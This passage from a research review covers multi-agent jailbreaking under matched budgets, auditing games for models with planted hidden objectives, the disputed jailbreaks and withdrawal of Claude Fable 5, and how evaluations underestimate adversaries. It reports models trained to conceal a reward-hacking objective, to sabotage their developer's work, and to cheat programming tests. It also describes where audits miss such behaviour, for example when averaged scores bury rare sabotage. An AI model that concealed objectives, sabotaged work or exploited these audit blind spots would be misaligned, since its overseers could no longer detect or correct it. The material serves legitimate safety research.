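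The results still suggest a risk for red teams made of AI agents. If an automated judge wrongly accepts a worthless answer, a shared memory will store the method as a success, and other agents may copy it. The team would then report many false jailbreaks, all caused by one error in the judge. Human testers working separately exploited a grader in Anthropic's invited test. Agents with a shared memory might spread such a trick much faster, though Vaid did not test this.

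### What survives an equal budget

No study here compares a group of attacking agents with a capable lone attacker when both use exactly the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela made that comparison for agents answering questions that require several facts. They tested a lone agent against five group designs, including specialists, debate, and separate workers with a judge choosing among their answers. All had the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while working out its answer.

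With 500 thinking tokens, the lone agent answered an average of 39% of questions correctly across four models and two question sets. Debating agents answered 38% correctly, and separate workers 31%. Groups did better only with 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. At every higher token limit, the lone agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the lone agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a group write from C. Since M comes entirely from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

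I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that receives only a summary may miss a detail it needs, and no summary can add facts missing from the original.

The argument depends on the lone agent making perfect use of all the information it has. Real models can overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so a group that filters the material well may match or even beat the lone agent. This could happen in long hacking sessions, for example, where agents can lose track of passwords. Unlike people answering a fixed question, attackers also learn new facts from the target as they go. A group may collect those facts faster, although a lone agent with the same number of queries could in principle collect them too.

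Separate workers should also do better at jailbreaking than they did in this experiment. Here they had to split a small thinking budget, and a judge had to choose between their answers, whereas a working jailbreak is usually easy to recognise.

*PACE* (2026) reports a similar result from a wider set of 474 comparisons across eight studies, in which the single model could also draw several samples or had a matched budget. Groups of agents scored about four percentage points lower on average, but only about one point lower in the 114 comparisons that controlled thinking tokens or the number of rounds. Groups did better at financial research that they could split into parallel parts, and worse at software and planning tasks where each step depended on the last.

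When Zhang and colleagues gave five jailbreak methods the same limits on conversation length, retries, queries and strategies, the ranking changed substantially and some methods lost much of their lead. Differences in how the methods wrote their prompts explained most of the remaining variation in success. Repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could also rival methods that deliberately devised many strategies. Part of the apparent benefit of clever organisation therefore comes from searching more.

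On this evidence, the gain from running isolated agents in parallel mostly disappears when a lone agent can make as many attempts. Memory still helps, but a lone agent can keep one too. The gain from dividing the work is the most likely to depend on having a group. Xing and colleagues show that a well-organised team can beat a badly organised one with fewer tokens, but they don't show that it would beat a strong lone agent that kept notes and used its whole allowance. The inequality I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M) gives some reason to doubt that it would on short tasks. A team is most likely to win on long jobs with separable parts.

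Groups also remain faster, because ten agents can use up a budget in roughly a tenth of the time one agent would need. This could matter against an active defender. In one of the trials by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a defending agent noticed the attack after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. A lone attacker might have barely started by then, but the attacker in that trial was a team of communicating agents, and it still took over no machines.

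## Do many auditors find a hidden objective more often than one?

Nobody knows what hidden objectives a real model has, if any, so researchers test auditors with an *auditing game*. One team trains a model to have a secret objective, auditors who don't know the objective investigate the model, and the first team grades their conclusions. Researchers can then measure how often auditors find the objective, alone or together.

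### A planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that several later experiments build on. The game imitates a problem that could arise in ordinary training. Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a program that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that learned about these mistakes might aim for high scores instead of helpful answers.

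The team started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They taught the model that these mistakes were real by training it further on made-up articles, company memos and research abstracts, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

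The other five mistakes served as a test. The model exploited those as well, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new mistakes it read about in news articles during a conversation. So it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. The team also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

### Four human teams

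The auditors had about a day to look for anything worrying, then up to two days to explain the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed mistakes of reward models and identify more than 90% of those mistakes.

Three teams received the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and samples of its training data. Roughly 450 of the 4.5 million general training texts were made-up documents. Two of the three teams could also use *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and could only send the model text and read its replies.

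| Team | Access | Hours with at least one person working | Total person-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and data | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Text only | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

For the successful teams, the hours run until someone found the made-up documents. After that, the rest was easy.

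The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders. One member, in New York, found the documents by 10:49 in the morning, before most of the others had woken up in California. Marks and colleagues then made that person Team 1 so that the rest could carry on without knowing the answer. The table seems to show one person working 20 times as efficiently as a team with the same tools, but that person was the fastest member of a larger group and was separated from it because of the result. If the organisers had kept the group together, the table would show a team that won in 90 minutes.

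The New York auditor was also fairly lucky. They entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase from the game's instructions, and inspected the features active at the full stop. The revealing feature came up only after almost 200 others. A simpler tool might have done just as well. When the organisers later ran an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence, the 20th result was a made-up document.

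Team 4 put in the most work but identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd habits. The team sometimes came close to the answer. For example, when asked to rate its own tendency to flatter on a scale of 1 to 10, the model gave an average of 8.5. But the team could not rule out more mundane explanations, such as the developers having trained each habit directly, which the other teams could check against the data. The model would have described all 52 mistakes if Team 4 had asked about the fictional Oxford study that listed them, but nobody on the team knew to ask.

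The four teams differed in size, skill and access, so the game can't show whether larger teams do better, but it does show how easily auditors overlook a clue. Team 3 won partly by collecting hundreds of samples from the model and noticing repeated mentions of reward models. Yet it had also generated a few long texts that briefly mentioned the mistakes, and it overlooked those mentions. Two teams investigated why the model gave the current year as 2025, which was only a side effect of the made-up documents. Some auditors searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept adding to its answers, but the model added them because it had learned that reward models gave them higher scores.

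### One investigation or ten

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as the organisers like. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI investigator that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, the investigator won 13% of the time. One of its main faults was sticking with an early theory. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

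According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the combining agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. Each investigation took three to eight hours. If each investigation has a 13% chance of producing a correct answer, the pooling formula gives about a 43% chance that at least one of four independent investigations does so (1 − 0.87^4), and about a 75% chance with ten (1 − 0.87^10).

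| Use of the investigations | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One investigation | 13% |
| Ten, with one report picked at random | 13% |
| Ten, combined by an agent | 42% (measured) |
| Ten, with a judge who recognises any correct report | 75% |

Ten investigations and a combining agent did about as well as four investigations would have done with a judge that always recognised a correct answer. The formula is more trustworthy here than it is for human testers, because every investigation uses the same agent on the same model from the same starting point. If the investigations share a blind spot, the 13% single-run success rate already reflects it. A poor estimate of that rate is also unlikely to explain the shortfall, because the true rate would have to be about 5% for ten runs to include a correct answer only 42% of the time.

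The most likely explanation is that the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer. On average, only 1.3 of the ten reports would be correct, and in about half of the cases with any correct report, there would be exactly one. A majority vote would almost never work, because six or more reports would be correct less than 0.1% of the time. The combining agent therefore needed good reasons to choose an answer that few reports supported. If it succeeded only when at least one report was correct, it did so in about 56% of those cases. That share would be lower if it sometimes worked out the answer from clues in wrong reports.

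As with isolated attackers, a single agent given ten times as long could in principle have done the same investigations one after another and then compared its own reports. The improvement seems to have come from starting each investigation afresh, which stops one early theory from dominating, and then reading all the results together. The rates may also overstate how often the investigator would succeed on other models, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

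Auditors are sometimes limited more by their evidence than by their judgement. In *DeepFact* (2026), AI agents checked factual claims, and each agent then reviewed another's verdict alongside its own. The verdicts reached after review were more accurate than the reviewed agent's original ones. Weaker agents reviewed stronger ones about as well as the reverse, so the limit seemed to be the evidence the agents had gathered. A reviewer can often settle a factual claim by reading a source, but a claim about a model's objective is a theory of why it behaves as it does, and several theories may fit the same behaviour.

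### Fewer false alarms

The human teams and the AI investigator knew there was a hidden objective to find. A real auditor also has to consider that the model may be fine, and an auditor who flags every model is useless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied attacks on AI companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A malicious customer can use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, sometimes with training data in which every item looks harmless. False alarms matter here because a company that blocks too many honest customers will lose them.

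The auditing agent could read the customer's training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. In the combined version, another agent received the conclusions of ten audits, could read their full records, investigated further and gave a final score. Both versions had the same tools.

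| False alarms allowed | Harmful models detected, one agent | Harmful models detected, combined audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

The combined audits did better in every row, but their lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 15. The lead depends on the threshold the company chooses, because it treats every model that scores at or above that threshold as harmful. To avoid all false alarms, the company must set the threshold above the highest score that any harmless model received in any audit. The lone agent audited harmless models 100 times, and one audit with a very high score was enough to push the threshold towards the top of the scale. At that threshold, only nine of its 160 audits of harmful models counted as detections.

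If the company accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, it can ignore the five highest-scoring of those 100 audits when it sets the threshold. The threshold falls, and the lone agent detects far more harmful models. Combined audits gain much less from the change, presumably because an agent that reads ten reports can notice when one differs from the rest and check why. Much of the benefit of combining audits therefore came from removing rare, extreme mistakes. Across all possible thresholds, combining audits has a modest advantage. A randomly chosen audit of a harmful model scored higher than one of a harmless model about 84% of the time with combined audits and 79% with one agent.

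The figures for no false alarms are also fragile, since each depends on a single worst audit. Egler and colleagues gave the lone agent different sets of tools, and its detection rate with no false alarms ranged from 0% to 45.3%. The highest rate came with one extra tool, which ran a standard set of harmful requests adapted to whatever attack the agent suspected. With 5% false alarms, the same agent detected 57.6% of harmful models, slightly more than the combined audits did without that tool. Adding a second extra tool, which summarised the training data, cut the rate with no false alarms to zero.

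One well-chosen tool can therefore help about as much as ten extra audits, though the audits may be easier to arrange. Each audit took a few minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120.

The answers treated as correct were themselves debatable. One model labelled harmless had been trained on Kashmiri texts and sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. An agent that gave it a high score had noticed real behaviour. An organiser can count that score as a false alarm, but a company might want to know about the behaviour.

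### What auditors miss

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator on *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. When it could only chat with the model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It did well on behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, and badly on many that depend on the topic or on who is asking.

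One behaviour, for example, was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting. Another tool made the model write messages that a user might send, and a helper model supplied varied starting points. Some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

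Another tool had the model continue a piece of text instead of answering as an assistant. The investigator didn't use this tool at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, and its overall success rate was no better than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues then had a helper model write many different inputs for the tool and give all the results to the investigator. Success rose to 58.0%, the highest of any set of tools. This setup divided the labour but also meant many more attempts, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

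Tools can also mislead. One of them supplied summaries of 50 conversations that a separate auditing program had already held with the model. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who could only chat. Half of them used their questions to test theories from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation, which the others almost never considered. The summaries made some behaviours easier to find and others harder:

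| Planted behaviour | Found by chatting alone | Found with the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Overall, the summaries slightly lowered the success rate, to 30.9%, so an organiser who had to choose one method for every auditor would leave them out. But an organiser with several auditors could cover both behaviours better by giving the summaries to only some of them than by having everyone chat.

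Investigators sometimes had the evidence but misread it or failed to follow it up. One planted behaviour was to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described exactly that, but investigators took it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. One tool pointed to features connected with the format of programming tests, yet investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

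Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a theory but hard to come up with the right theory. This seems to conflict with the shortfall in the combined investigations, where the right theory was probably often among the ten reports. But *AuditBench* hardly tests the choice between theories, because only one of the investigator's ten guesses has to be right. An auditor who had to give a single answer would do worse, but we can't tell from the scores how much worse.

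The results also depend on how the models learned their behaviour. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest type had learned from example conversations instead of written descriptions, and had undergone stricter training in secrecy. On these models, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone. Marks and colleagues likewise warn that their game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data, because some of the training texts stated the secret outright. If an objective emerged by accident, the data might contain no such text.

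### How a group can lose what it has found

A large audit can find the evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's method for auditing new models. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other models had no such training. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and tasks from around 700 starting instructions, scored them and wrote a report on each model.

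The reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Sam Bowman, a human researcher, then had two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97%, and the chance for each of the other two models below 50%.

The automated auditor had already found clear examples of sabotage by all three models and almost always flagged them in its notes on individual transcripts. The evidence was lost when the software combined those notes into an overall report. Averaging scores can also hide rare sabotage. If 1% of a model's transcripts score 10 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.08. All five models in the game also misbehaved in milder, erratic ways, which further hid the difference between the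 sabotaging models and the harmless ones. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the company's public ones.

Auditing differs most from jailbreaking in how a group should use its results, since a jailbreaking group needs only one attempt that works. Auditors who went by their most alarming result would flag harmless models as harmful, as the lone agent did when its threshold was low enough to catch most harmful ones. Going by the average instead would have cleared two saboteurs. Bowman used the highest scores to choose which transcripts to read. The agent that combined ten audits of fine-tuned models could work in much the same way, since it had the full records and could run its own tests.

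More searching creates more to read, which takes time. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but in the process it produced many transcripts that looked worrying and that a person needed to review. Combining more investigations would create the same problem. With twenty investigations instead of ten, the chance that at least one report was right would rise from 75% to 94%, but the combining agent would have to reject about 17 wrong reports instead of about nine.

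## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026?

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same Anthropic model with different safeguards. The model is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards that send risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after weeks of red teaming, and withdrew it three days later because of a US government directive. The episode allows a rough comparison between what testers found before the release and what others found afterwards.

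### The tests before release

The published red teaming results mostly concern cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes realistic tasks such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. The company chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would result from the safeguards and not a lack of skill. A *task-specific* jailbreak gets the model to complete one such task, while a *universal* jailbreak here means one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks.

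| Tester | Effort | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two task-specific jailbreaks, on simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Fable 5 | Answers to single questions; some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | About five days on each of two approaches | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
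| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Fable 5 | 5% of short tasks |

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers, including the US government and its own staff, had spent thousands of hours in total and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The hours it has itemised come to little more than 1,000, nearly all from its own estimate for the public bounty. That estimate implies one attempt every 36 seconds, so either most attempts were very quick or people worked for longer than Anthropic thought.

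The bounty hunters also worked under restrictions that a real attacker could avoid. They could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, but it still completed only 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

The UK institute made the most worrying discovery. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In two more days, the team extended it to some multi-step attacks, though not reliably to complete ones, and the institute was still improving the method when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute warned against judging robustness by how long its jailbreaks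 took, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

As in Anthropic's earlier invited test, the lack of a universal jailbreak was only limited evidence. If attackers found one per 10,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour test would find none about 90% of the time, but 10,000 members of the public spending ten hours each would find about ten. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks called the protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" in SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*, and doubted that they would stop attackers with enough time, resources and motivation.

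### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards using several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots as evidence and said the model had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

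Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already public. SecurityWeek does not specify which outputs came from another model, or which model that was. Opus 4.8 is an obvious candidate because it answers the requests that Fable 5 hands over, but that is a guess. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

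The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic said a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model to continue despite its refusals, while the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks still worked. But refusal training is also a safeguard, and under a broader definition, any output that really came from Fable 5 when it should have refused would be a jailbreak, even if the output was harmless.

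In independent tests, Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judging models agreed. The attacks produced 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, with at least one in every category of harm. They worked particularly well for misinformation but almost never for exploit development and ransomware, which the classifiers are meant to block. These results suggest that someone could honestly show Fable 5 breaking its rules without having access to its most dangerous skills.

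The security expert Bruce Schneier did not draw this distinction. His two-sentence post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), treated the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed.

### The finding behind the directive

The US government acted on a different finding. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government that had been testing Fable 5. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

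Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report by its researchers. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

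Officials described the finding as very serious. Sacks argued that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is very serious, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix this one or withdraw the model. Officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that the first call had included no details.

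The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It said the demonstration it had seen identified a few simple, already known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later acknowledged that the model had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them. But Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

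Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and that part of the process was manual. She thought the model had not bypassed anything but had done the ordinary work of defenders, who find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She argued that any attempt to prevent this would make the model worse at defence.

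Kahn (2026) noted in *Fortune* that attackers could also use such a process to find flaws. But it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful capability, finding several vulnerabilities and combining them into an attack without human help. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

The published evidence fits Anthropic's account better than the officials' strongest claim. In one test of turning browser flaws into attacks, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Someone with full access to Mythos's abilities should therefore be able to show results that weaker models can't match, but the public descriptions of Amazon's report include no such results.

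Still, flaws that a small model can exploit are a poor test of how far a bypass could go. The same method might have worked on harder flaws, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says whether anyone tried. Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from Anthropic or an expert it chose, and officials may have had information they didn't publish.

### The return and the new classifier

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine programming. The company also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

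Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. The 99% figure suggests that Anthropic could block at least one version of it, but the extra false alarms harm defenders in the way she expected. The figure covers only the known technique, and the 2023 patches were better at stopping particular wordings of shared jailbreaks than the ideas behind them.

Anthropic now sorts jailbreaks into three groups: minor, narrow harmful and universal. Minor jailbreaks get the model to do something that is probably harmless but that the safeguards block as a precaution, or sometimes something ambiguous. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

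It is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others can obtain the method. Amazon's finding would score low on added capability if weaker models can do the same, but it would probably score high on availability, since the press described it within days. The proposal does not yet include a way to weigh these scores against each other, so the same dispute could arise again.

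### Eleven jailbreaks that already existed

Fable 5 also faced methods that people had developed for older models. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and offers a product for scanning models, ran its catalogue of known ones against Fable 5 before the model went offline. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. (Hall also blames Pliny's post for the directive, which Anthropic and Axios contradict.)

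This figure comes from a vendor, and Hall does not say how large the catalogue was, what the requests were or what counted as a success. Before the release, an unnamed Anthropic partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 did not comply with any of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. Both results could be right if 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks worked only on other subjects, or if they came from reports that were never public.

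If 0DIN's count is correct, 88% fewer shared exploits worked on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8, so most quickly lose their value. But anyone with the catalogue would still have had 11 working jailbreaks on the first day without inventing any. A lone tester starting from nothing would have lacked this advantage, even with the same skill and hours. The true number may be higher than 11, because the withdrawal cut the testing short.

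Franco better shows how ready-made methods compare with a search that adapts to the model's replies. Fixed templates succeeded against Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%), while the most successful adaptive attack succeeded in 393 of 7,826 (5.02%). Each adaptive attempt could include many messages, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the templates worked on at most 0.2% of the 7,826 requests. Old exploits are probably more useful as material for a new search than as ready-made attacks.

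### One person, several agents and the public

Pliny's claim can't show whether a team of agents finds more than a person working alone does. Pliny had years of experience with jailbreaks, and nobody has published what Pliny could do without the agents or what a beginner could do with them. If Anthropic's description is right, Pliny achieved less against the cyber safeguards than the UK institute's red team had before the release.

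Amazon's finding is also weak evidence about group size, because the number of researchers and their hours are not public. Reports conflict on what the other five companies did. Axios reports only that the companies called officials, while officials quoted by Fox Business said the companies had helped to find the workaround. If six companies found it independently within three days, it must have been easy to find, and it would be surprising if thousands of hours of earlier testing had missed it.

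Earlier testers may have seen similar behaviour and ignored it. The bounties rewarded completed offensive tasks, so a method that only got the model to do routine defensive work would have earned nothing. If so, the red teamers missed Amazon's finding because of their instructions, and adding more testers without changing those instructions might not have helped. The tests had already shown that narrow jailbreaks existed, but not whether the government would tolerate one.

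The public had the model for only about three days in June. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but we don't know how many tried to break it, and those who failed had little reason to say so. The bounty hunters mostly attacked a different model, with fewer tools, for prizes that depended on particular tasks. Pliny and Amazon chose their own goals and standards of success. Differences in skill, time, access and incentives could each explain who found what.

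## Do capability evaluations underestimate organised adversaries?

A capability evaluation is a good guide to misuse only if the people who later misuse the model get about as much out of it as the evaluators did. The worry about organised adversaries is that they will get more. The argument has three premises:

1. Organised adversaries have more time, variety and money than evaluators.
2. More time, variety and money increase what people can get a model to do.
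3. Evaluators do not correct for this difference.

If all three hold, evaluations underestimate organised adversaries. Nearly all the evidence concerns hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked. Extra effort clearly increases what models achieve in hacking, but a single well-equipped team can often supply that effort, and evaluators have some advantages that attackers lack.

### Time, money and variety

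According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers now get only days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Developers provide this access voluntarily, so evaluators are in a weak position to ask for more.

Good tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, which are among the adversaries the test is supposed to imitate and probably have more money than an evaluator.

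After a release, adversaries can keep working for months, using tools that did not exist when evaluators tested the model, so results can go out of date quickly. In a study by the research organisation RAND, people had eight hours to solve hacking exercises with the help of chatbots from August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models run commands on a computer. With models available in April 2026 and prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, it solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

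Both the model and the tool had changed, so the comparison doesn't show what better tools alone would have added in 2025. But anyone still relying on the first study in April 2026 would have badly underestimated what a novice could do, let alone an organised group.

It is less clear that adversaries try a wider variety of approaches than evaluators. They can hire specialists but must recruit in secret, while an evaluator can open a contest to thousands of strangers. The 464 entrants in the prompt injection contest probably tried a wider mix of approaches than most secret groups could.

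### What a larger budget adds

The clearest measurements of extra effort come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular. Evaluators normally limit how long an agent can work by capping its tokens or turns. With older models the cap made little difference, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and wasted most of any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change in November 2025, and that newer models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

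AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve them.

In AISI's evaluations, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI suggests, for example, that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25), so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the success rate would be about 35% at 100 million tokens, and reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion.

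The cost of a larger token budget depends on how many tasks someone has to attempt. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At 25 times those prices, one attempt with 1.25 billion tokens would cost roughly $250 to $1,500, a small sum for a criminal group with a valuable target. An attacker may need to attempt only one task, but evaluators have to cover many that attackers might choose. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost an evaluator $125,000 to $750,000.

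The trend must flatten eventually because a success rate can't exceed 100%. It also may not apply outside hacking. AISI notes that results from METR, another evaluation organisation, suggest that larger budgets eventually stop helping on some software tasks. AISI's samples were also too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

Irregular suggests judging budgets by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is small, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A budget near the lowest point gives an evaluator good value, and an attacker who can start again would often stop a run there too. But some tasks take a long run to solve, and an attacker who badly wants to solve one will pay more. A budget that gives good value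 can therefore be too small to reveal everything a model can do.

Attackers benefit from more attempts as well as longer ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Even without further improvement, an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

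### What better tools add

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite two early examples. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported a 5% success rate on one type of software flaw and 24% on a harder type. Google's Project Zero team raised these to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, the reported success rate with GPT-4o was at most 40%. A team at Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, then reached 92% in five weeks.

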